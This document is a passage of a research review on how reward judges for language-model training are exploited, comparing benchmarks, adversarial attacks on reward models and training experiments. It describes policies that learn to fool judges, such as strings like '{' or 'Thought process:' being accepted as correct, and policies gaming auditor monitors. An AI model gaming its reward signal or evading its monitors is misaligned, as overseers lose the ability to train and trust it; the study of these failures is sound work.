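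Early gains in accuracy can also overstate how much a policy has improved. In Wang's experiments, accuracy on the policy's sampled training answers rose early and then fell for 11 of 12 combinations of policy and judge. Wang checked four of these and found that the policy had mostly become more likely to repeat the answers it already gave most often.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that making an objective hard enough to game can push the optimizer into pursuing it properly. On this view, a judge can have flaws as long as they are harder to find than better answers. How hard it is to find better answers depends on the policy and the questions, so a judge that works well on easy questions may fail on difficult ones.

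### Worst case over reachable answers

An image leaderboard tests every classifier against the same small range of permitted changes to each picture, which makes the scores comparable. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that research on language models has lost this advantage. Researchers almost always let the attacker use any input, and they have no common standard for which inputs count as valid. Success is also harder to define because it depends on whether a free-form answer is harmful, and the language models that often judge this can be fooled.

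Tamber and colleagues have a good test for whether an attack has succeeded. A model that scores text has failed if it scores a rejected answer above the preferred one, which anyone can check. But their results also show why the permitted inputs need a limit. They edited rejected answers for up to 512 steps and scored 256 candidates at each step, so a single attack could use about 131,000 scores, whereas Lyu and colleagues' policy received 76,800 in an entire training run.

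With that budget, swapping in words that another language model rated as plausible fooled an ordinary reward model on 99.3% of rejected answers and one hardened with several kinds of adversarial training on 97.0%. These rates are close, so Tamber and colleagues also counted the edits needed, which averaged 49 for the ordinary model and 83 for the hardened one. They found that a smaller budget makes models look more robust than they are.

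Many of these edited answers are ones that a policy would hardly ever write. For a developer choosing a judge, the relevant worst case is the worst over answers that the policy can reach. One way to write this is

$$W_J(K) = \max_{\pi:\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le K} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[J(y) - G(y)\big],$$

where $G$ is the gold label on the same scale as the judge's score. This is the most that the judge can overrate any policy within $K$ nats of the starting one. The limit $K$ does the work that 8/255 does for pictures. It is the same for every judge tested with a given starting policy, so the results are comparable. A different starting policy can reach different answers, though, and may put the judges in a different order. A judge therefore has no single worst-case score that holds for every policy.

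Any particular attack gives only a lower bound on $W_J(K)$. But $W_J(K)$ is pessimistic about ordinary training, because a policy can learn to use a flaw only if it samples the flaw during the run.

A KL penalty or a short run keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which gives it less freedom than an unconstrained attacker. But the penalty sets no fixed limit, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. When Beigi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a penalty, its sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the penalty it reached 53.8%, so the penalty prevented about two-fifths of the rise. The penalty also lowered the model's score on their measure of helpfulness by 9 points. Stopping early likewise cuts off genuine improvement along with exploitation.

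### Flaws that training never samples

Reward judges have a counterpart to gradient masking. If none of the policy's answers contains a flaw that the judge would reward, training does not reinforce the flaw, and the judge looks robust at the end of the run. A judge that gives every answer in a group the same score also looks robust, because the policy learns nothing from those scores.

Gradient masking is a property of the classifier, while whether a judge's flaw goes unsampled depends on the policy, the random seed and the training recipe as well as the judge, so a judge that holds up against one policy may fail against the next.

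Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a judge on the preferences of a larger reward model, which also served as the gold standard. They then trained one policy on the judge's score in the usual way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The policy fooled the judge if the judge ranked its answer above one that the gold standard preferred, and this happened on only about 8% of 128 prompts.

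Bukharin and colleagues trained another policy to attack the judge. Its reward was high when the judge rated an answer highly and a second judge, trained with a different random seed, did not. This policy fooled the judge on 99% of the prompts. It had the advantage of generating four answers per prompt, from which the researchers kept the one on which the two judges disagreed most. But four independent tries, each with an 8% chance of success, would succeed at least once less than 30% of the time, so the extra tries explain little of the difference.

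Ordinary training had not exposed most of the judge's flaws, even when it ran far too long. For a developer using exactly that recipe, the 8% figure may be more useful. The 99% figure is a warning about what could happen if the policy or recipe changes. Similar attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, which gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

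The random seed can also determine whether a judge passes. Wang measured how far a judge's false-positive rate had moved from its starting value toward 1. Four runs paired the smaller policy with the strongest judge and differed only in seed. One crossed the halfway mark, at step 119, and the other three never did in 150 to 250 steps. The average in the later part of training was 0.37, fairly close to the halfway mark, so the runs differed less than a pass/fail count suggests. But a developer who ran only one of these seeds and used that threshold would have had a three in four chance of approving the judge.

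Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of a broken attack suggest some checks for a judge. The checks below are our own inferences, not established tests.

| Warning sign for a classifier | Counterpart for a judge | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | A short training run produces more accepted wrong answers than a long one | The policy learned to solve the problems |
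| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | Answers borrowed from another policy fool the judge more often than answers from the policy trained against it | The trained policy can't write such answers |
| An attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails | A long run with no KL penalty, rewarded only for accepted wrong answers, finds almost none | The judge checks answers exactly, as a calculator would |
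| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses | Random samples from the starting policy include a kind of accepted wrong answer that training never reinforced | Right answers earned a higher score |
| A larger budget doesn't help the attack | More steps, more answers per question or a weaker KL penalty doesn't increase exploitation | The policy already earns nearly full marks honestly |

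The original signs assume that the attacker is trying to cause errors. A policy rewarded for a high score might produce fewer errors when it has more freedom, if it finds honest answers that score just as high. The checks are therefore more reliable with a policy trained to find errors, like Bukharin and colleagues' attacker, than with an ordinary policy.

### Retraining the judge

Image defenses usually stay fixed while an attacker works on them, but a developer can retrain a judge on the policy's latest answers. The judge then only needs to be accurate on answers that the policy can reach before the next update, a much smaller set than it could reach in a whole training run. Each update requires a fresh batch of trusted labels. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a policy may exploit the judge faster than people can supply corrections, or may learn to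 fool the people too.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining on small models, with a larger reward model standing in for human labelers. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new judge and then trained a policy against it. The judges became harder to exploit and true scores rose, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round with every method. Training each new judge on the data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives.

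Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also robust, while policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimization. The FAR.AI essay had similarly suggested periodically returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the updated judge. An attack could then fool the judge once without lasting harm, provided the same attack didn't work again.

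Developers can also harden a judge before training a policy against it. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attacker's answers to the judge's training data as examples of bad answers, and then attacked the new judge. After two rounds, their attack stopped working. Policies could also train for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking, which is stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of one attack.

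The image literature gives a reason for caution. The FAR.AI essay cites Papernot and colleagues (2017), who found that adversarial training with small changes could produce networks that resisted the usual attacks but failed on adversarial examples made for another model. Tamber and colleagues found similar gaps in text-scoring models. Training against word and character changes did not reliably protect the models from inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences often failed to protect them from word and character changes, although it did give reward models some resistance.

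Combining the methods helped when the reward models were used to train policies. A language model grader preferred policies trained with the hardened reward models to those trained with the ordinary one, by 46.5% to 42.5% in one comparison, with the rest ties. The most strongly hardened reward model had a higher loss than the ordinary one on held-out preference data but produced better policies, so a developer who ranked the two by that loss would have picked the wrong one.

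Beigi and colleagues call a retrained judge a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. They also trained an auditor, a small network that reads the judge's internal activity and reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits. On the programming task, the cheating rate was 56.9% with ordinary training, 32.3% with a retrained judge, and 18.4% with the auditor. They credit the auditor's continuous monitoring, but they froze the auditor during this training, so it could not adapt to new exploits any more than the retrained judge could. Its advantage may come from reading the judge's internal activity, or from its earlier training against a policy that tried to evade it.

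An auditor is also a model, so its errors can raise the reward too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as one proxy chasing the next, since the models a defense oversees may also learn to game that defense.

When judges are retrained, a developer also needs to compare how quickly new labels repair them. A judge that is easy to fool at first could still be the better choice if it improves faster, and a test of the frozen judge would not measure that improvement.

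## Fixed benchmarks of reward judges and how well they predict training

Training a policy against every candidate judge takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare judges first on a fixed benchmark, which is a static adversary. Preference benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the best of several answers, and probe sets measure how often it accepts worthless ones.

### Preference benchmarks

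Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A judge earns a point by scoring the better answer higher, so guessing earns about 50%. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, count 2,985 prompts in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the answers come from earlier tests of chatbots. The coding items pair a correct program with a buggy one, and some others use wrong answers meant to mislead judges in general.

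Good judges soon had little room to improve their scores. *Think Twice* (2025) lists scores of 93.8% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 92.0% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and 87.6% for InternLM2-7B-Reward. On RMB, another preference benchmark in the same comparison, the Skywork judge drops from first to last among the three.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so a judge is less likely to have trained on them. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If a judge ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it picks the right answer out of four only 73% of the time.

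| Subset | Prompts | Fault in the wrong answers | Source of the labels | Score of the leading judge in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors | two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | they break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | a program checked the rule | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | a wrong result | majority vote of sampled answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
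| Safety | 450 | they comply with a request the model should refuse | a rubric, then a manual check | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | they answer a slightly different question | the way the answers were produced | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | a wrong answer where several right ones exist | manual check | 81.2% |

The leading judge, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. Two general-purpose models used as judges scored lower, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%.

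The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. Malik and colleagues wanted a wide mix because they had found that a judge tends to slightly favor the writing of the model it was built from, so a benchmark with answers from only one model could give some judges an advantage.

### Probe sets

A probe set contains answers that no competent grader should accept. Lyu and colleagues used 14 families of them, including lone symbols, gibberish and answers that only claim to be correct. Thirteen families came from an earlier study. The fourteenth consists of phrases such as "Thought process:" that only open a line of reasoning, and it came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025). For most families, Lyu and colleagues took the most common string and submitted it to seven judges as the answer to each of 471 mathematics problems. A judge's score on a string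 is the share of problems on which it accepts the string as correct.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, accepted "{" on 69% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. xVerify-0.5B-I, a specialized judge with about a fourteenth as many parameters, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 strings.

These differences barely showed on ordinary answers. On the policy's own answers, the six judges Lyu and colleagues measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones) of 0.93 to 0.99.

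Small variations in a string matter because a judge's acceptance rate for one string can differ by up to 67 points from its average for the whole family. A probe set also doesn't show how often the policy produces each string, a frequency that Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure includes.

### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. This is a weak search because all $n$ answers come from the unaltered model. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the starting policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 2.5 for 32.

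Frick and colleagues argue that picking the best of 32 answers moves a policy about as far as common kinds of reinforcement learning do. Runs without a KL penalty can move it much further. In two of Wang's policy-judge pairs, the policy had moved between 5 and 16 nats by the time the judge's false-positive rate had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 1. Best-of-n selection would need about 400 answers per question to move a policy 5 nats and more than 20 million to move it 16. The comparison is rough because training also changes a policy in ways that don't affect its score.

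Benchmarks predict the results of this weak search well. Malik and colleagues had 113 judges each pick from 16 answers to questions from seven test sets, including mathematics, programming and factual recall. The Pearson correlation between a judge's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line. A fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger models, but those models got so many answers right that the choice of judge made less difference.

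Frick and colleagues tested judges with a method between selection and full training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine judges each ranked the answers, and each judge's top-ranked answer was labeled "chosen" and a lower-ranked one "rejected". The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a separate copy of the model on each judge's pairs, making chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO changes the model's weights, but in this setup the model never wrote new answers for the judge to score, so training could not keep searching for the judge's errors.

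Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. The best model scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which means people prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained model scored 1178, slightly above the models trained with four of the nine judges.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. Of the three judges listed earlier, InternLM2-7B had the lowest RewardBench score, but training with it produced the best model, which scored 1204. The models trained with Skywork and Nemotron scored 1173 and 1172.

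Frick and colleagues' own benchmark predicted the results much better. It includes 16,038 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena visitors had voted on, and a judge's accuracy on such votes was the best predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. But with nine judges, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also chose this measure after comparing many, so 0.77 probably overstates how well it predicts.

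They raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80 by scoring each judge near the low end of its results across kinds of prompt instead of by its average. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one area. The improvement is too small to mean much with nine judges, but the idea is the same as ranking classifiers by their worst group. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) treats findings like this as a reason to build leaderboards that look for a judge's shortcomings.

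### When the policy keeps writing new answers

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning using the same judges. They trained ten judges from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Every judge then served in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. If $G$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi_J$ the policy optimized for the judge and $\pi_G$ the policy optimized for the gold standard, they measured the outcome as

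$$\frac{G(\pi_J) - G(\pi_0)}{G(\pi_G) - G(\pi_0)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the judge worked as well as the gold standard itself.

The Spearman correlation between a judge's accuracy on RewardBench and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes new answers at every step and the judge scores them. By Kendall's rank correlation, the more accurate of two judges gave the better outcome in about 83% of comparisons for selection and 73% for PPO. The link was weakest in mathematics, where accuracy on mathematics items correlated at 0.61 with selection results on the same kind of item and at only 0.15 with PPO results.

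Wen and colleagues also tried to improve the test by using answers from the model they were about to train, but this did not consistently help. For PPO, pairing very good answers with middling ones helped more, presumably because training pushes the policy toward answers that score near the top. For selection, the best pairs contrasted middling answers with poor ones. The best test items for a judge can therefore depend on how hard the developer will optimize against it.

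*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also reports that RewardBench scores correlate only weakly with the results of optimizing a policy. Scores correlate much more strongly on a benchmark that compares each right solution with many wrong ones. This benchmark also keeps right and wrong solutions similar in other respects, so a judge can't score well by relying on differences in style.

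Malik and colleagues found a sharper contrast between best-of-16 selection and training. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 judges and averaged each result over nine test sets. The figures in their table give a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between a judge's RewardBench 2 score and the training result. But three of the judges had been deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72, although the benchmark scores of the remaining 14 have a correlation of +0.65 with best-of-16 results.

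| Study | Judges | Use of the judge | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 selection | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO on 16 answers per prompt | 0.77 on their own benchmark, negative on RewardBench (Pearson) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | best-of-n selection | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO | 0.61 (Spearman) |
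| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72, or −0.72 without three deliberately bad judges (Pearson) |

The negative figure comes from five judges that were a poor match for the policy. Malik and colleagues built three of them from a different descendant of the policy's Llama base model, and trained the other two on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. These five scored between 65.8% and 72.6% on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 58.5, up from 54.1 before training. The judge with the highest benchmark score ranked first of the 17 in best-of-16 selection but fifteenth in PPO.

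The remaining nine judges matched the policy. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%, yet the nine policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, scoring almost 19 points higher on the benchmark gave no benefit in training. The benchmark did identify the deliberately bad judges, so it can help a developer discard very poor candidates, but here it was no help in choosing among the good ones.

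Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring judge and apply it to a model related to their own policy. They found the same pattern with several other benchmarks, so running a second benchmark would not have fixed the problem.

These results may also understate exploitation, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each judge from any point in training, over a variety of settings. If a policy improved and then learned to exploit its judge, the results would show its peak but not the later collapse.

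### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A benchmark could aim to predict exploitation directly, but Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommend using the degree of over-optimization to help design benchmarks, not as the end goal. For example, a judge that gives every answer the same score would do perfectly on such a measure, but a model trained with it would learn nothing from its scores.

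Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a milder form of this problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A judge's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart its scores are. They measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the judge's scores over the current policy's answers.

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a question equally often, and two judges score them as follows.

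| Answer | True value | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Fair | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Judge A orders all three pairs correctly. Judge B gets one pair wrong, so its accuracy is 67%, but its reward variance is 1,900 times higher than A's. Under plain policy gradient training, which adjusts the policy in proportion to differences in score, the first small step raises the true value 44 times as fast with B as with A. B would give a better policy if training stopped early, but if training ran forever, A would lead the policy to the good answer and B to the fair one.

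Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that misranks almost every pair of answers.

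The training method matters because GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which would make A and B about equally fast in this example. Rescaling all of a judge's scores by one constant is less effective, because a judge may use most of its range for answers that the policy never writes. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with standard language models support their conclusions, and that the conclusions also apply to GRPO.

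Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the judge. The same judge may separate one policy's answers clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's, so the best judge for one policy may train another slowly. That could partly explain why Malik and colleagues' mismatched judges did badly, though their final results don't show whether the cause was slow training or exploitation. A developer can usually distinguish the two by following a run. If the policy is exploiting the judge, the judge's score climbs while the gold label improves little or not at all. If training is merely slow, both barely move.

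### Judges tuned to their test

A benchmark score is also less informative if developers used the benchmark to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated code from 1 to 5. After Wahi tuned the model's instructions on 15 directories of code, its ratings on them exactly matched those of senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 directories, which includes those 15, agreement was only 51.9% with the same instructions. Agreement on the other 39 must therefore have been about 41%.

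Overfitting probably explains much of the drop, but the labels changed as well. Engineers had rated only the 15 directories. A separate language model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, had rated the other 39. Some of the disagreement there could be that model's error. The tuning set was also tiny, so a single directory was worth almost 7 percentage points. (Wahi elsewhere gives its size as 10 cases.)

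Some reward judges may also be overfitted to preference benchmarks. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' judges than for judges Malik's team had trained. The team suspects that some developers had fitted their judges to the first version.

After excluding ties, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tuned judging instructions on 500 items from RewardBench 2 and tested them on the remaining 1,263. Testing on separate items guards against memorizing particular items, but it gives less protection against fitting the judge to the benchmark's style, because the two sets share the same sources and kinds of wrong answer.

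### Judges differ in more than accuracy

Most of these correlations come from judges that also differ in size, family and training data. Frick and colleagues' nine judges range from 7 billion to 340 billion parameters and come from six families. The two Athene judges took the top two places, although one has nearly nine times as many parameters as the other. The two Skywork judges finished within three points of each other, both slightly below the untrained model. Something the judges in a family share, perhaps their training data, may have mattered more than accuracy. If so, nine judges provide little more evidence than six would.

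A benchmark and the outcome it is meant to predict can also share a bias. Frick and colleagues drew both their most predictive items and their measure of success from Chatbot Arena votes. A judge that favors the style those voters prefer would do well on both, even if it were no better at recognizing a correct answer. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the outcome for style, the correlations on the human-preference items fell slightly, so style seems to explain some, but not most, of the correlation.

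The correlation also depends on which judges are compared. Frick and colleagues picked popular judges with high RewardBench scores, so the scores covered only a narrow range. The correlation can be negative within such a group even if it is positive among judges in general. Adding a few terrible judges widens the range and can raise the correlation, as Malik and colleagues' 17 judges show.

Wen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by building every judge from the same model and changing only the labels. But randomly reversed labels produce scattered errors, while the flaws a policy exploits are often systematic, such as accepting a lone "{". Their correlation of 0.61 for PPO may therefore be higher than it would be for real judges.

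Testing a judge on the policy's own answers may help, since Wang found that judges better at separating right answers from wrong ones were fooled less severely (a Spearman correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of policy and judge). But those combinations share judges and policies, so they are not 12 independent observations. To find out whether accuracy itself protects a judge, researchers need to train the same policy against judges that differ, as far as possible, only in accuracy. Lyu and colleagues came close by using a judge and its fine-tuned version, and the policy exploited the more accurate one more often.

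## Training experiments: which judges are exploited, and how far

The most direct way to compare reward judges is to train a policy against each one and check the policy's answers with a gold label. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the usual design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not afford to collect enough labels from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the large one.

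As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score (set to zero at the start) closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to the results. The peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The same $\alpha$ worked for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ shrank as the models grew. To see the effect, take $\alpha = 1$. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

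If judges share $\alpha$ and differ only in $\beta$, their curves never cross once $d$ exceeds 1, so the judge that is best after moderate training is still best after far too much training. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Both findings would support choosing a judge by a static test.

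But these reward models all had the same architecture and learned from the same source of labels, so they probably had similar flaws. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formula might fail for stronger policies. The rise and fall itself seems common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found it in training methods that use no separate reward model.

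### Twelve policy-judge pairs on school mathematics

Wang compared judges from several model families, using two Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first trained each policy on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems, then trained it with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps. Eight frozen judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, supplied the rewards without access to reference answers. Wang tested 12 pairs of policy and judge, with two to four random seeds per pair.

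Some judges say "Yes" more readily than others, which makes their raw acceptance rates hard to compare. For each pair, Wang therefore set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers before training. If $F_0$ is the judge's false-positive rate at that threshold before training and $F$ is the rate later on, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.161 to 0.47, so the fooled fraction was $(0.47 - 0.161)/(1 - 0.161) \approx 0.37$.

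The table gives results for the smaller policy. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, measured on the policy's own answers before training. The later false-positive rates and fooled fractions are averages over steps 101 to 150. The last column gives accuracy on 200 held-out problems, which was 33% before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate later | Fooled fraction | Accuracy at step 150 |
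|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9% |

The static false-positive rates were very poor estimates of what the judges would accept later, and the size of the error differed between judges. Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B started within two points of one another and finished as much as 13 points apart.

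No judge detectably improved held-out accuracy. The largest average gain for any of the 12 pairs was 3.7 points, about one standard error, measured at the best of 20 or more checkpoints. Meanwhile, the judges accepted a growing share of these held-out answers. Qwen2.5-3B accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% at step 150, although fewer were correct by then.

To check whether training could also fail for reasons unrelated to the judge, Wang repeated it with the gold label as the reward, using two seeds per policy. After 150 steps, the larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems had risen by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe could improve that policy when the rewards were correct. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). Its lack of improvement under the judges is therefore little evidence about them. Its declines are more informative,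 because its held-out accuracy was still 32% after 150 steps of gold reward but only 2% after training with OLMo-2-1B as the judge.

### What the policies learned to write

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times that number, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice Roseville's population, so the correct answer for Sun City is 12,000. At training step 22, the smaller policy worked out 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, added 1,000 and answered 1,550. The judge, Qwen2.5-3B, accepted this. Before training, Wang had sampled two answers to the same problem, 7,000 and 14,500. Both were wrong, and the judge had accepted 14,500.

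Wang classified the first error in 220 answers that the judges had accepted and the gold label had marked wrong. The policy had chosen a wrong plan in 127 of them, made an arithmetic slip in 54 and misread a quantity in 28. It had reinforced kinds of mistake that it was already making, rather than discovering strange strings of symbols. A test on the policy's own answers contains many mistakes of these kinds.

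Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern when models trained on their own verdicts about GSM8K answers, with their reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families was only a partial defense, still accepting 55% of the wrong answers. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first kept the false-positive rate at zero throughout training.

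Wang also tested whether wrong answers that fooled one judge would fool another. Those that had fooled Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B partly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, while those that had fooled the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly did. If this pattern holds generally, a developer can't count on a second judge to catch what a good first judge misses.

### How well starting accuracy predicted the order

With the smaller policy, AUC ranked the seven judges in the table nearly in order of their resistance to being fooled. The rank correlation was 0.89, and every mistake was a swap of two neighbours. AUC matched the order of final accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.93 by the table's figures. Wang also trained the larger policy against four of these judges, and their fooled fractions were in the same order as with the smaller policy, which was the order predicted from AUC.

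The correlation of −0.69 with the fooled fraction over all 12 pairs is weaker. Its 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, which is too narrow because the pairs are not independent.

AUC was much less useful for choosing between judges with similar scores. With the larger policy, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B had AUCs of 0.697 and 0.702, but their fooled fractions were 0.80 and 0.98. Size was also of little use for comparing judges from different families. Within each family the larger judge did better, but the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

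To find a better predictor, Wang screened eight candidate measures on the first eight policy-judge pairs and picked the calibration slope, which measures how quickly an answer's chance of being right rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with the fooled fraction was 0.95 on those pairs, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then recorded a cryptographic hash of the choice, so that nobody could change it unnoticed, and tested it by training the smaller policy against three new judges with four seeds each.

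AUC ordered all three new judges correctly, while the calibration slope got one of the three comparisons wrong. The calibration slope's average error in predicting the fooled fraction was about twice as large as AUC's, at 0.19 against 0.10. Picking the best of eight measures on only eight pairs had probably favored a lucky one, much as a leaderboard favors inflated scores. But three judges are too few to prove that AUC is better, since a random guess would order them correctly one time in six.

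Another possibility is that a judge resists exploitation longer when the gap between its ability and the policy's lower ability is larger. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this. The first compared Qwen2.5-3B, which has 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, with Qwen2.5-7B, which has 4.9 times as many as the larger one. If the gap determined resistance, the 3B judge should have resisted at least as long as the 7B judge. But its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. The difference was in the same direction in the second comparison, but with 12 pairs Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability.

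These results come from one task, one judging prompt and policies far smaller than those developers deploy. The judges gave single-token verdicts without reasoning first, and none had extra training as a judge, though such training makes a difference.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which are judges that are given the reference answer. A verifier must recognize when an answer is equivalent to the reference but written differently, such as π/4 for 45°. A program with hand-written rules checked each answer first, and the verifier checked only the answers it rejected. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on mathematics problems.

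Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 20,000 examples of correct verification improved its judgments of the answers that the rules had rejected. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The fine-tuned version would clearly rank higher on a static test.

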